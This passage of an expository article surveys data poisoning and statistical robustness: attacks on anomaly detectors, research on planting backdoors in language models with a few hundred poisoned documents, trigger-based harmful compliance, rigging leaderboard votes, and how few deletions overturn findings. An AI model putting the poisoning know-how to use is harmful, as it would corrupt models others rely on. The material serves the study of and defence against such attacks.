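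In simulations with 100 starting points, 2 to 100 dimensions and 500 attack steps, the attacker still made linear progress when the program discarded the stored point nearest to the new one, although this rule might seem safer because it preserves the variety of the data. Progress was faster in higher dimensions. On real web traffic, with 250 starting points and 20 kinds of exploit, the attacker had to overwrite at most 35% of the starting number of points before the program accepted the exploit.

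The defender does much better if the attacker controls only a fixed share ν of the incoming points. Kloft and Laskov analyze this case for the rule that removes a copy of the mean. They assume that honest points are drawn independently from a distribution centered on the original centroid, that they all lie within r of it, and that the program always accepts them. On average, attack points push D forward by ν/n per step and honest points pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n. These balance when D = ν/(1 − ν), and the expected displacement is at most this value however long the attack lasts. An attacker who sends 5% of the traffic can expect to move the centroid by at most 0.053 radii.

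The assumption that the program accepts every honest point is unrealistic, because honest points can fall outside the region once it has moved. Kloft and Laskov drop it in a further theorem, but require the system to reset and stop learning if the false alarm rate exceeds a limit α. They also assume that honest points are distributed symmetrically around the original centroid. The ceiling becomes

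(ν + α(1 − ν))/((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For ν = 5% and α = 0.1%, this is 0.054 radii, almost the same as before. More traffic doesn't dilute the poison here, because the poison's share of the traffic is fixed, but the honest traffic keeps pulling the centroid back.

### Language models and the 250 documents

Earlier work on poisoning language models' training data usually assumed the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it. Larger models train on more text, so the same percentage means more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the attacker needs that many.

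They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of data, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

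The documents were meant to plant a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger phrase. Here, the model was meant to produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. It did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so their share fell by a factor of about 22 while the attack stayed about as effective.

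In another experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, using poisoned examples to teach it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more of these examples when they were densely packed into batches (the groups of examples a model processes together). The researchers suspect that the number of separate updates on poisoned data also matters.

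The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The formula they fitted to these results implies that this hundredfold increase raises the number by only three or four, though they caution that other formulas could fit about as well. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and the switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

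Training on clean data after the poison did weaken the backdoor. Further pretraining on clean text slowly reduced how often the trigger made the model switch to German. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 later clean examples reduced the Llama backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. Examples that directly opposed the behavior worked much faster. After training on 100 German questions with English answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to German on fewer than 30% of triggered prompts.

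The figure of 250 also applies only to a simple behavior. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that even 2,500 documents had only a weak effect when the behavior was more complex.

### Is the trigger a subgroup with no clean members?

The kettle example suggests a possible explanation for these results. If the trigger phrase never occurs in clean text, every document that contains it is poisoned, just as every rating is fake in a region with no genuine ratings. Adding billions of ordinary documents doesn't change this group, just as adding ratings from elsewhere doesn't change that region's average. This is only an interpretation, because a network is not an average and the bound from the previous section doesn't apply to it.

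This explanation fits the difference between triggered and ordinary behavior. Souly and colleagues found that the backdoored 6.9-billion-parameter model performed about as well as the original on standard tests. The poisoned share does matter for overall quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on data with different shares of corrupted tokens and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity on that text was roughly proportional to a power of the poisoned share.

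For a plain average, that power is 2 if we measure damage by squared error, because a share η of poison moves the average by an amount proportional to η, and the added squared error is the square of this shift. Halder and colleagues prove that a power of 2 is also typical of a broad class of smooth models trained to their optimum. The powers they measured in real models were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. They hypothesize that this happens because training stops before the model has fully adjusted in the directions where its error changes most slowly. Whatever the power, a fixed number of corrupted documents does less overall damage as the dataset grows.

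But the subgroup explanation can't be literally true. In a group with no clean members, one poisoned document should be enough, yet 100 were too few. Clean examples without the trigger should have no effect on the group, yet training on them afterwards weakened the backdoor. An average also doesn't depend on the order of the data, but 20 poisoned examples were enough for Llama when they came at the start of fine-tuning and not when they came at the end.

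Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Homeopathic Learning* by keeping the poison fixed and adding clean data. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers, all for prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, without those instructions, on the lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists from the original model to the training data, for prompts with other names or no name, the resulting model answered in German for 72% of prompts containing Michael. It didn't do so for other names.

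Extra training steps don't explain the change, because training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German. An image classifier behaved similarly. Clarke and colleagues took pictures of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch and labeled them as 7. With 500 of these, the classifier misread 9.8% of other patched digits as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labeled, unpatched pictures of 0 to 4, it misread 60.5%.

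If the group were fixed in advance, clean data from outside it would have no effect, so these results count against the simplest version of the explanation. But they make sense if the model has to learn what defines the group. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears with a request for numbers, so the model can attribute the German to either one. The clean lists rule out the request for numbers as the trigger. When the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions, or removed the names from all the lists, the effect disappeared.

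Clarke and colleagues describe this with a small regression model. Let k be the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones, and let q measure how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The share of the trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger is

L = 1/(1 + c/k + c/(a + qn))

The constants *a* and *c* come from a penalty that keeps the model close to its original state. The penalty works like adding *a* examples that contain only the task and *c* examples that contain only the trigger, none of which show the trait. Clarke and colleagues chose *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to 0.76.

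As the number of similar clean examples grows, the last term in the denominator approaches zero and L approaches k/(k + c). This is the subgroup formula k/(k + m) with c imaginary clean members in place of m real ones. It fixes two faults in the simple explanation. A handful of poisoned documents now has little effect, because the c imaginary members outweigh it. Since c doesn't grow with the dataset, the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same.

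The regression model also has gaps. Clarke and colleagues found that about 50,000 poisoned lists, without any clean data, could teach one model to answer in German, which the formula doesn't predict. They also saw the effect weaken again when the poison became so rare that a batch contained less than one poisoned example on average. They cite earlier experiments in which clean data did dilute the poison. In one, a backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the examples used to teach a model human preferences were poisoned.

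Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, reach a different conclusion about clean data. In their model, each item is a point with random variation in every direction, and the trigger is a shift of a certain size in one direction. Let k be the number of poisoned items, n the number of items in the class they came from, and A the size of the shift relative to the natural variation in that direction. When poison is rare and the trigger is strong, the attack's progress from no effect to its maximum depends on one of two fractions:

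- kA²/(kA² + 2n) for a linear model
- kA⁴/(kA⁴ + 4n) for a simple model that can learn to detect the trigger

These formulas also resemble the subgroup formula, but n is now in the denominator because every clean item varies a little in the trigger's direction and so counts as a partial member of the group. If k stays fixed while n grows a hundredfold, the trigger must become 10 times stronger in the linear model and about 3.2 times stronger in the other model.

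The slower growth only partly explains the near-constant number of documents, though Seddik and Seddik present it as a mechanism for it. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained at the standard ratio had about 22 times as much data as the smallest. By this theory, it should have needed a trigger about 2.2 times stronger, but they used the same one throughout. The theory doesn't include the size of the network, which also grew and may have made up the difference. A rare phrase may also be a poor match for the theory, since a clean document either contains the phrase or doesn't.

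An attacker can't always compensate for dilution with a stronger trigger, either. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) vary the trigger's strength in the training data while keeping the poisoned share and the trigger's strength in use fixed. For the linear models they analyze, the attack works best when the training trigger has an intermediate strength. Very strong triggers make the poisoned examples so easy to classify that they have little influence on what the model learns. An intermediate strength also worked best against an image-recognition network with 5% poisoned data. Seddik and Seddik avoid this problem by assuming that the trigger is equally strong in training and in use.

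## How few items can overturn a conclusion?

Suppose the shop gives a "recommended" badge to products that average at least 4 stars. The kettle averages 4.2 over 1,000 ratings, so its *margin*, the distance between the statistic and the threshold at which the conclusion changes, is 0.2 stars. Since k replacements move an average by at most kR/n, overturning a conclusion with margin g takes at least gn/R replacements. For the kettle, that is 0.2 · 1,000/4 = 50. Fifty replacements can lower the average to exactly 4, which still qualifies, so removing the badge takes 51.

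### Counting the edits

Insertions and removals change the number of ratings as well as the sum, so it is easier to count stars. The kettle's ratings add up to 4,200 stars and the badge requires 4,000, which leaves a surplus of 200. In general, a mean that exceeds a threshold t by a margin g has a surplus of gn, and each edit can use up only part of it:

- replacing an item at b with one at a uses up R
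- inserting an item at a uses up t − a
- removing an item at b uses up b − t

For the kettle, these are 4, 3 and 1 stars. To take the badge away, an attacker therefore needs 51 replacements, 67 insertions or 201 removals (if the kettle has that many 5s).

The same method works for a vote of 5,050 to 4,950. If each vote for the winner counts as 1 and each vote for the loser as 0, the average is 0.505, the threshold is 0.5 and the surplus is 50. Each replacement reduces the surplus by 1, so 51 replacements reverse the result, to 4,999 against 5,001. Each insertion or removal reduces it by only ½, so either attack takes 101 votes. A replacement is two edits, so replacement takes 102 edits, almost the same as the 101 needed for insertion or removal.

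The general limit for removals, kR/n, is much looser here. It rules out a reversal only when fewer than 50 items are removed, because its worst case is a lopsided dataset rather than a close vote.

### Deleting items from a known dataset

When we have the dataset, we can find the largest possible shift exactly. Deleting k items leaves a mean of

(total − sum of deleted items)/(n − k)

Deleting any k items leaves the same number of items, so we raise the mean most by deleting the k smallest values, which leaves the largest sum. For example, deleting the 1 and the 2 from 5, 5, 4, 2, 1 raises the mean from 3.4 to about 4.67. To find the fewest deletions that raise the mean past a threshold, we keep deleting the smallest remaining value until the mean crosses it.

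This method also helps when an attacker has inserted k fake ratings, because deleting the k lowest ratings gives the highest average that the clean data could have had. Suppose the kettle has five 1s and at least fifteen 2s. Deleting the 20 lowest ratings removes 35 stars and leaves an average of 4,165/980 = 4.25, a little below the limit of 4.265 calculated from the overall average alone. Any conclusion that holds after every possible deletion of k items also holds for the clean data, whichever k items were fake.

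### Why regression is harder

Sorting works for a mean because each item adds its own value to the sum, whatever the other items are, but in a regression, the effect of deleting one item can depend on which others remain.

For example, suppose we fit a line through the origin to 1,000 points at x = 1, y = 1 and two points at x = 100, y = 0. The least-squares slope is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², or 1,000/21,000 ≈ 0.048. Deleting one of the two distant points raises the slope to only 0.091, because the other still keeps it low. Deleting both raises it to 1. Statisticians call this *masking*, where each point appears to have fairly little influence while the other is present.

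There are too many possible sets of deletions to try them all. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that 400 items contain more than a billion sets of four. At one second per set, checking them all would take 33 years.

Gabbay, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Causal Claims via Cardinality Repairs*, study how many records one must delete to move an estimated causal effect into a chosen range. They prove that finding the smallest such set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Part of the difficulty is hitting a range, because even for a plain average, landing in a narrow range can require choosing numbers that add up to a particular total, whereas crossing a threshold only requires sorting.

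Gabbay and colleagues therefore use a faster search that may miss the smallest set. In records of twin births, they estimated that being the heavier twin lowered the probability of dying in the first year by 0.016. Deleting 270 records, or 1.1%, shrank the estimated reduction to 0.0009, though a smaller set might do the same.

### Approximating the worst deletion

Broderick and colleagues approximate the worst set of deletions in four steps.

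1. Give every item a weight of 1. Deleting an item means changing its weight to 0.
2. Calculate how fast the estimate changes as each weight changes, starting from the full dataset. This derivative is the item's *influence score*. In a first-order expansion, the predicted effect of deleting a set is minus the sum of its scores.
3. Sort the scores and choose the items whose deletion should move the estimate furthest in the desired direction.
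4. Delete those items and repeat the original analysis.

The last step matters because the scores are only approximate. If the conclusion changes in the repeated analysis, deleting that many items is enough. If it doesn't, deleting a different set of the same size might still change it.

For a plain mean m, the influence score of a value x is (x − m)/n, which is Hampel's influence curve divided by the number of items. In 5, 5, 4, 2, 1, the score of the 1 is −0.48, so the approximation predicts that deleting it will raise the mean by 0.48. The true rise is 0.6. The approximation ranks the items correctly, but it divides by n, while the exact formula for deleting k items divides by n − k. When k is 1% of n, the predicted shift is only 1% too small.

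For the slope in a simple regression, an item has a large score if its x value is far from the center of the data and its y value is far from the fitted line.

### Published findings that a few deletions reverse

Broderick and colleagues applied the method to a study of microcredit (small loans to poor households) in Mexico with about 16,500 households. Only some communities got access to loans, and the estimated effect on business profit was the difference in average profit between households in those communities and households in the others. The estimate was −4.55 dollars every two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of 5.88.

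One household had an influence score large enough to reverse the estimate's sign. Removing it changed the estimate to +0.40 and lowered the standard error to 3.19. Removing 15 households gave an estimate of +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant benefit. Profits have no upper or lower limit, so a single household could have this much influence even in a large sample.

The original estimate was less than one standard error from zero, so the change of sign isn't very surprising. But more precise estimates can also change sign. In 2008, Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Researchers surveyed participants about their health a year later. For six of the seven health outcomes that Broderick and colleagues checked, deleting less than 1% of the respondents reversed the sign of the estimated effect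 of having insurance.

The table compares two of these outcomes with results from Progresa, a Mexican program that gave cash to poor households. Researchers also measured whether the program raised consumption among other households in the same villages.

| Estimated effect | Estimate (standard error) | Deletions that remove significance | Deletions that reverse the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid on the chance of not being in poor health | 0.099 (0.018) | 100 (0.43%) | 155 (0.66%) |
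| Medicaid on days when poor health did not limit activities | 1.317 (0.563) | 10 (0.05%) | 73 (0.33%) |
| Progresa on poor households, latest period | 33.9 (4.5) | 435 (4.14%) | 697 (6.63%) |
| Progresa on other households, latest period | 21.5 (9.4) | 3 (0.07%) | 30 (0.70%) |

The first estimate is more than five times its standard error, yet deleting 155 people reverses it. The result for poor households in Mexico is much harder to overturn. Three deletions made the result for non-poor households insignificant, even though Progresa's researchers had already removed those with very high consumption.

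### Why a larger sample does not help

Broderick and colleagues explain this fragility as a low ratio of signal to noise. The signal Δ is the margin, meaning the change that would overturn the conclusion. The noise σ is the standard error multiplied by √n. For a plain mean, σ is the standard deviation of the data. To a first approximation, deleting a share α of the data can overturn the conclusion when

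Δ/σ ≤ T

T depends on α and on the shape of the distribution of influence scores, but it never exceeds √(α(1 − α)). For α = 1%, this limit is about 0.0995, and T is 0.0266 if the scores follow a bell curve.

In a standard test, an estimate is significant at the 5% level if the same ratio, its distance from zero divided by σ, is more than 1.96/√n. This threshold shrinks as n grows, but T approaches a constant. For a bell curve and α = 1%, the two are equal at about 5,400 items. In any larger sample, deleting the worst 1% of items can change the sign of a statistically significant estimate.

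Collecting more data doesn't protect a conclusion against changes to a fixed share of the items, for the same reason that it doesn't dilute poison that stays at a fixed share. If a million people vote and split 505,000 to 495,000, the winner's share is ten standard errors above half, yet reversing the result takes only 5,001 replacements, about 0.5% of the votes.

A result can be fragile even when the data has no outliers and the model is well chosen. Broderick and colleagues simulated datasets of 5,000 points from a straight line with bell-curve noise and fitted the correct model. When the noise was large compared with the slope, deleting under 1% of the points reversed the sign of the fitted slope.

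A finding of no significant effect is always fragile in a large enough sample, because overturning it only requires pushing the estimate past the significance threshold, which moves closer to zero as the sample grows. For example, none of seven microcredit studies in different countries found a significant effect on profit. In each study, deleting under 1% of the households changed either the sign or the significance of the estimate.

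### Language-model leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by popular vote. A user submits a prompt, reads answers from two models and picks the better one or declares a tie. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a score θ. The probability that model i beats model j is

1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The site estimates all the scores together, so a vote between the leader and a weak model also affects the leader's position relative to the runner-up. Unexpected results have the most influence, because a vote moves the scores more when they gave its result a lower probability.

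A ranking changes in jumps, so it has no useful derivative. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead use the difference between two models' scores, which changes smoothly. They start with the closest pair, delete the votes that most influence the difference, and refit the scores to see whether the two models swap places. They also run 100 trials on each dataset, deleting a random 1% of it each time, and count how often the leader stays first.

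| Dataset | Deletions that change the leader | Share of dataset | Leader unchanged after random 1% deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% | 77% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% | 100% |
| Chatbot Arena, judged by a language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% | 100% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% | 100% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% | 100% |

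The Chatbot Arena votes come from a historical dataset in which two versions of GPT-4 held the top places. In both deleted votes, one of these versions had lost to a much weaker model. Huang and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.1, to compare the answers, and both times it chose the answer that the human voter had rejected.

The lead was also very small. After Huang and colleagues removed every match involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 deletions instead of 2. Deleting 1% of the votes at random, about 575, was also enough to displace the leader in 23% of trials.

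Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking is more stable because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and mostly graduate students as judges. But MT-bench also compares only six models, so its leader may simply have been further ahead.

The figure of two votes shows how much damage fake votes already in the data could have done. If two of the 57,477 votes were fake, the other model may have led in the clean data. The figure doesn't show how many votes an attacker would need to add, because it counts deletions, and an outsider usually can't delete other people's votes.

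Huang and colleagues cite experiments by Min and others in which an attacker added a few hundred rigged votes, out of 1.7 million, and significantly changed the top rankings. Those votes could help a model even in matches where it didn't take part, whereas every vote deleted in the Chatbot Arena tests involved at least one of the two models that swapped places. To add such votes, an attacker has to work out which model wrote which answer, but other researchers have shown that this is possible. Requiring logins and limiting how often each user votes would make such an attack harder.

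### Where the approximation fails

The regression with two distant points shows how badly influence scores can underestimate a shift. The scores identify the right two points, but they predict that deleting both will raise the slope from 0.048 to 0.093, and it actually rises to 1. Someone relying on that prediction would conclude that no two deletions could raise the slope above 0.5. Refitting without the two points would reveal the error here, but it may not in other datasets, where the scores identify the wrong points.

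*Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) constructs such a case. In its dataset, one variable equals 1 for about 1% of the items and is almost 0 for the rest. That 1% keeps the variable's coefficient at about 0.6. When those items are removed, tiny differences among the remaining items determine the coefficient, which jumps to about 140. The method of Broderick and colleagues doesn't detect this weakness.

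Broderick and colleagues also combined the seven microcredit studies in a single model and looked for deletions that would reduce the estimated variation between countries. When they refitted the model without the chosen 0.5% of households, the estimated variation went up instead.

For a set that one has already chosen, a *Newton step* gives a more accurate approximation because it takes into account that the deleted items no longer help to determine the fit. It is exact for a plain mean, where it amounts to dividing by n − k instead of n, and for least-squares regression. For logistic regression, the type of model behind the leaderboard scores, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) analyzes a simple case with bell-curve data. Its formulas imply that when the number of parameters d is much larger than the number of deletions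 k, the Newton step's error is smaller by a factor of roughly √(d/k). But the Newton step needs a new calculation for every set, so one can't find the worst set by sorting individual scores.

Results that depend on several rankings are harder still. Biologists often compare gene activity in healthy and diseased cells, rank the genes, and then rank groups of related genes. *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?* (Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick, 2023) uses the influence scores of individual genes to search for cells whose deletion would change the top-ranked groups. In a dataset of more than 1,000 cells, deleting one cell changed at least two of the top ten groups.

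### Proving that no small harmful set exists

Finding a harmful set of 92 votes shows that 92 deletions are enough, but 50 others might also be enough. To rule this out, one needs an upper limit on the shift that covers every set of that size. Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate such limits for least-squares regression. They start from an exact formula:

shift = first-order part + correction

The first-order part is the sum of the removed items' influence scores, so sorting the scores gives its largest value. Removing items also changes the spread of the explanatory variables, and the correction accounts for this change. In the example with two distant points, the first-order part is 0.045 and the correction is 0.907. In better-behaved data the correction is small, so a rough upper limit on it is enough.

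To get that limit, Rubinstein and Hopkins reduce the problem to finding how long the sum of k vectors from a given list can be. The squared length of a sum is the total of all the dot products between its members, including each vector with itself. For each vector, they add up its k largest dot products with vectors on the list. They then add up the k largest of these totals. This may overstate the largest possible squared length, because the k largest dot products can involve a different set of vectors for each vector, but it can't understate it. If the largest first-order part plus the limit on the correction is below the margin, no set of k deletions can overturn the conclusion.

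Categories such as country or year can make the limit useless, because deleting every item from one country leaves no data for estimating that country's coefficient. A second version of the method first subtracts each category's average from its items, then considers every way of dividing the k deletions among the categories.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this version on a study of whether dictatorships report less accurate economic growth figures than democracies. Its regression had 209 coefficients, most of them for categories. Researchers using earlier methods had found that deleting 2.8% of the data could reverse the main conclusion. With the new method, they proved that deleting 0.7% or less could not, so the smallest share that could reverse it is between 0.7% and 2.8%. These upper and lower limits differed by a factor of two or three in many of the 14 regressions they checked.

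Without assumptions about the data, finding matching upper and lower limits is computationally intractable, so some gap is likely to remain in difficult cases. The method also doesn't yet cover logistic regression, so the figure of 92 for MT-bench is only an upper limit on the number of deletions needed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss smaller sets.

### Does it matter if near-equals swap places?

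If two models are almost equally good, a few votes will decide which ranks first. This isn't a fault in the ranking method, just as an election result of 5,050 to 4,950 isn't a fault in the count. One could argue that these tests show only that the models were close.

Huang and colleagues partly agree. They say small differences on a leaderboard may be noise, so they warn against treating the order as a definitive measure of quality. A site could show models as tied when the confidence intervals of their scores overlap. Under that rule, changing the set of models in first place on Chatbot Arena took 29 deletions instead of 2. That is still only 0.05% of the votes, but this rule also has a sharp cutoff, and two intervals may only just overlap.

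The objection is weaker for the Medicaid results, which are not close to zero by the usual statistical standard. Broderick and colleagues argue that standard errors describe only the uncertainty from random sampling, whereas real studies also lose people for nonrandom reasons, and policymakers apply the findings to populations that differ from the one studied. They therefore want researchers to report how few removals would overturn a result alongside its standard error, and to be more careful about generalizing from fragile results, though they don't call such results invalid or recommend discarding them.

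This is a good reason to report the number of deletions, but that number doesn't measure how likely a reversal is. The 155 people chosen for deletion in the Oregon data are the ones whose answers most favor the original conclusion, and ordinary nonresponse would be unlikely to remove exactly those people. Rubinstein and Hopkins also list as an open question whether results that survive many deletions generalize better.

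The worst case is more realistic with deliberate poisoning because an attacker chooses the items. If first place brings customers or investment, an attacker has a reason to manipulate the ranking even when the top two models are equally good, and a narrow lead reduces the number of items needed.

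## What happens when the values have no known bound?

If a form accepts any number, a single fake answer can move the average as far as the attacker likes. Suppose the shop also asks buyers how many minutes the kettle takes to boil, and 1,000 honest answers average 4 minutes. Adding one fake answer of 1,000,000 raises the average to about 1,003 minutes.

Inserting a value x into n values with mean m changes the mean by (x − m)/(n + 1), so an attacker can shift the mean by any amount M by inserting m + (n + 1)M. Collecting more values doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can insert a larger number.

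### The breakdown point

The breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far, depends on whether the attacker replaces or inserts items. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) gives Donoho and Huber's definition for insertions. Start with n clean items X and an estimator T. The attacker adds k items Y, which then make up k/(n + k) of the observed data. The breakdown point is the smallest such share for which

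|T(X with Y added) − T(X)|

has no upper limit over all possible choices of Y.

Adding one item can move the mean arbitrarily far, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of clean items. If the attacker replaces items instead, it is 1/n. *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) gives both figures, along with those for the median. With 1,000 clean answers, the attacker has to insert 1,000 fakes to move the median arbitrarily far, or replace 500 of the answers.

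*Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) points out that the mean has the worst possible breakdown point and that the best possible is 1/2. This upper limit applies only to *equivariant* estimators, for which adding the same amount to every value adds that amount to the result. An estimator that always returned "4 minutes" would never break down, but it is not equivariant.

The shop can't work out from the breakdown point how large the error can be when the attacker has too few items to cause a breakdown. To limit that error, the shop has to assume something about the honest values. Suppose 990 answers average 4 minutes and the other ten are all 1,000 minutes. The honest mean is 4 minutes if those ten are fake and about 14 if they are genuine. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* makes the general point that, without any assumption about the clean data, nobody can tell an extreme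 fake from a genuine extreme value.

### Clipping creates a range

*Clipping* replaces every value above an upper limit with that limit, and every value below a lower limit with the lower one. We can choose a center, measure how far each value is above or below it, and clip these distances to [−c, c]. The clipped distances lie within a range of 2c, so an attacker who inserts or replaces a share η of the observed data can move the average of the clipped distances by at most 2cη.

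If answers are clipped to within c = 3 minutes of a center of 4 minutes, an answer of 1,000,000 counts as 7. Ten fakes among 1,000 answers can then move the clipped average by at most 0.06 minutes.

The drawback is that clipping also changes genuine extreme values, which can bias the average even if nobody has tampered with the data. To limit this bias, let σ² be the average squared distance of the honest values from the center, called their *second moment* about it. For any distance x,

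(|x| − 2c)² ≥ 0

Expanding this and dividing by 4c gives

|x| − c ≤ x²/(4c)

The left-hand side is how far clipping moves a value that lies outside the window, and values inside the window don't move. Averaging over all the honest values shows that clipping moves their mean by at most σ²/(4c). *A Bias-Accuracy-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation* (Kamath, Mouzakis and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general version of this inequality, because clipping is also a standard step in private statistics.

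### Choosing the width

The clipped average therefore differs from the honest mean by at most

2cη + σ²/(4c)

A wider window lets the attacker do more damage but reduces the bias. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives 2η = σ²/(4c²), so the best choice is

c = σ/√(8η)

The two terms are then equal, and their sum is σ√(2η). For η = 1% and σ = 1 minute, c is about 3.5 and the total is about 0.14 minutes, or 8.5 seconds.

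| c (minutes) | Limit on poison | Limit on bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.250 | 0.270 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.125 | 0.165 |
| 3.54 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.141 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.025 | 0.225 |

An attacker can cause the total error of 0.14. Suppose 980 honest answers are 4 minutes and 20 are 11.07, so their mean is 4.14 and σ is 1. The attacker replaces ten of the high answers with 0. After clipping, ten answers are 3.54 above the center of 4, ten are 3.54 below it, and the rest are at the center. The clipped average is therefore 4, which is 0.14 below the honest mean.

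Here the limit on the shift is proportional to √η, rather than to η as it is with a known range, so halving the number of fakes lowers the limit by only about 29%.

The limit is lower if the honest values have thinner tails, meaning extreme values are rarer or less extreme. If the average fourth power of the distance from the center is at most M, the bias is at most about 0.105M/c³, by the general inequality of Kamath and colleagues. For a bell curve with standard deviation 1 that is centered correctly, M is 3. For η = 1%, the best c is about 2.6, and the total is 0.07 instead of 0.14.

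Kamath and colleagues show that clipping doesn't increase the random sampling error of an average, as measured by its variance, when the true mean lies inside the window. With 50 honest answers and a standard deviation of 1 minute, the standard error is 0.14 minutes. In larger samples, the limit on the error from poison and clipping is larger than the standard error.

To choose c, the shop needs values for η and σ. A wrong guess about η does limited harm. If the shop plans for 1% fakes and the true share is 4%, the limit is 0.35 minutes instead of the 0.28 it could have had. Estimating σ is harder, because one enormous fake inflates any standard deviation calculated from the observed answers. The shop would have to get σ from trusted data or knowledge of kettles. Unlike the range of star ratings, which the form enforces, σ would still be an assumption about how much honest answers vary.

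### Why clipping needs a rough center

The second moment about the center, σ², grows as the center moves away from the mean of the honest answers. If those answers have a standard deviation of 1 minute and the center is s minutes from their mean, then σ² = 1 + s². For η = 1%, a center off by 1 minute raises the best total from 0.14 to 0.20, and one off by 10 minutes raises it to 1.42.

If the shop chooses c without allowing for this error, the window may miss the honest mean. With a center of 20 minutes and c = 3.54, every ordinary answer counts as 16.46 minutes. Kamath and colleagues therefore require the mean to lie inside the window. The bias is then at most the variance divided by four times the distance from the mean to the nearer end.

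A rough center is enough to start with, because the shop can repeat the calculation. Suppose it knows only that its first center is within 3 minutes of the honest mean. The second moment is then at most 10, so the best window has c = 11.2 and gives an average within 0.45 minutes of the honest mean. Using this average as the new center, the shop can narrow the window to c = 3.9 and get within 0.155 minutes. A third round gets within 0.143, and further rounds hardly help. *Learning Entangled Single-Sample Gaussians in the Subset-of-Signals Model* (2020) uses the same strategy on data in which some values are much noisier than others, clipping around the current estimate and changing the width as the estimate improves.

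Some estimators start from a rough center and reduce the influence of values far from it. An attacker who can move the center can also move the final estimate, so the plain mean is a bad starting point. Catão, Resende and Orenstein (2025), in *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage*, study a broad family of these estimators. They prove that, with suitable settings, the estimators have a breakdown point at least as high as the center's, which is 1/2 if the center is a median. The estimators can still get close to the mean of a skewed distribution, even when it is far from the median.

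The window's edges can also depend on the observed data, as in the estimator studied in *Non-asymptotic analysis and inference for an outlyingness induced winsorized mean* (2021). The attacker's effect is again limited to the poison fraction times the width of the window, plus extra terms because the fakes can shift the edges.

Clipping introduces no bias if the honest values are symmetric about their mean and the window is centered exactly there, because the errors from the two tails cancel. But *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) notes that centering the window this way isn't practical, because the mean is unknown.

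### Variance can replace the range

A limit on the variance is enough to control deletions even without clipping. From here on, σ is the standard deviation of the data about their own mean. Deleting a share η of the items moves the mean by at most

σ√(η/(1 − η))

To prove this, let u be the mean of the deleted items minus the original mean, and let v be the mean of the remaining items minus the original mean. The original mean is the weighted average of the two groups' means, so

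ηu + (1 − η)v = 0

and therefore u = −(1 − η)v/η. Within each group, the average squared distance from the original mean is at least the square of the average distance. Hence

σ² ≥ ηu² + (1 − η)v² = v²(1 − η)/η

Solving for v gives the bound. It is sharp because the first step is an equality when all the deleted items share one value and all the remaining items share another.

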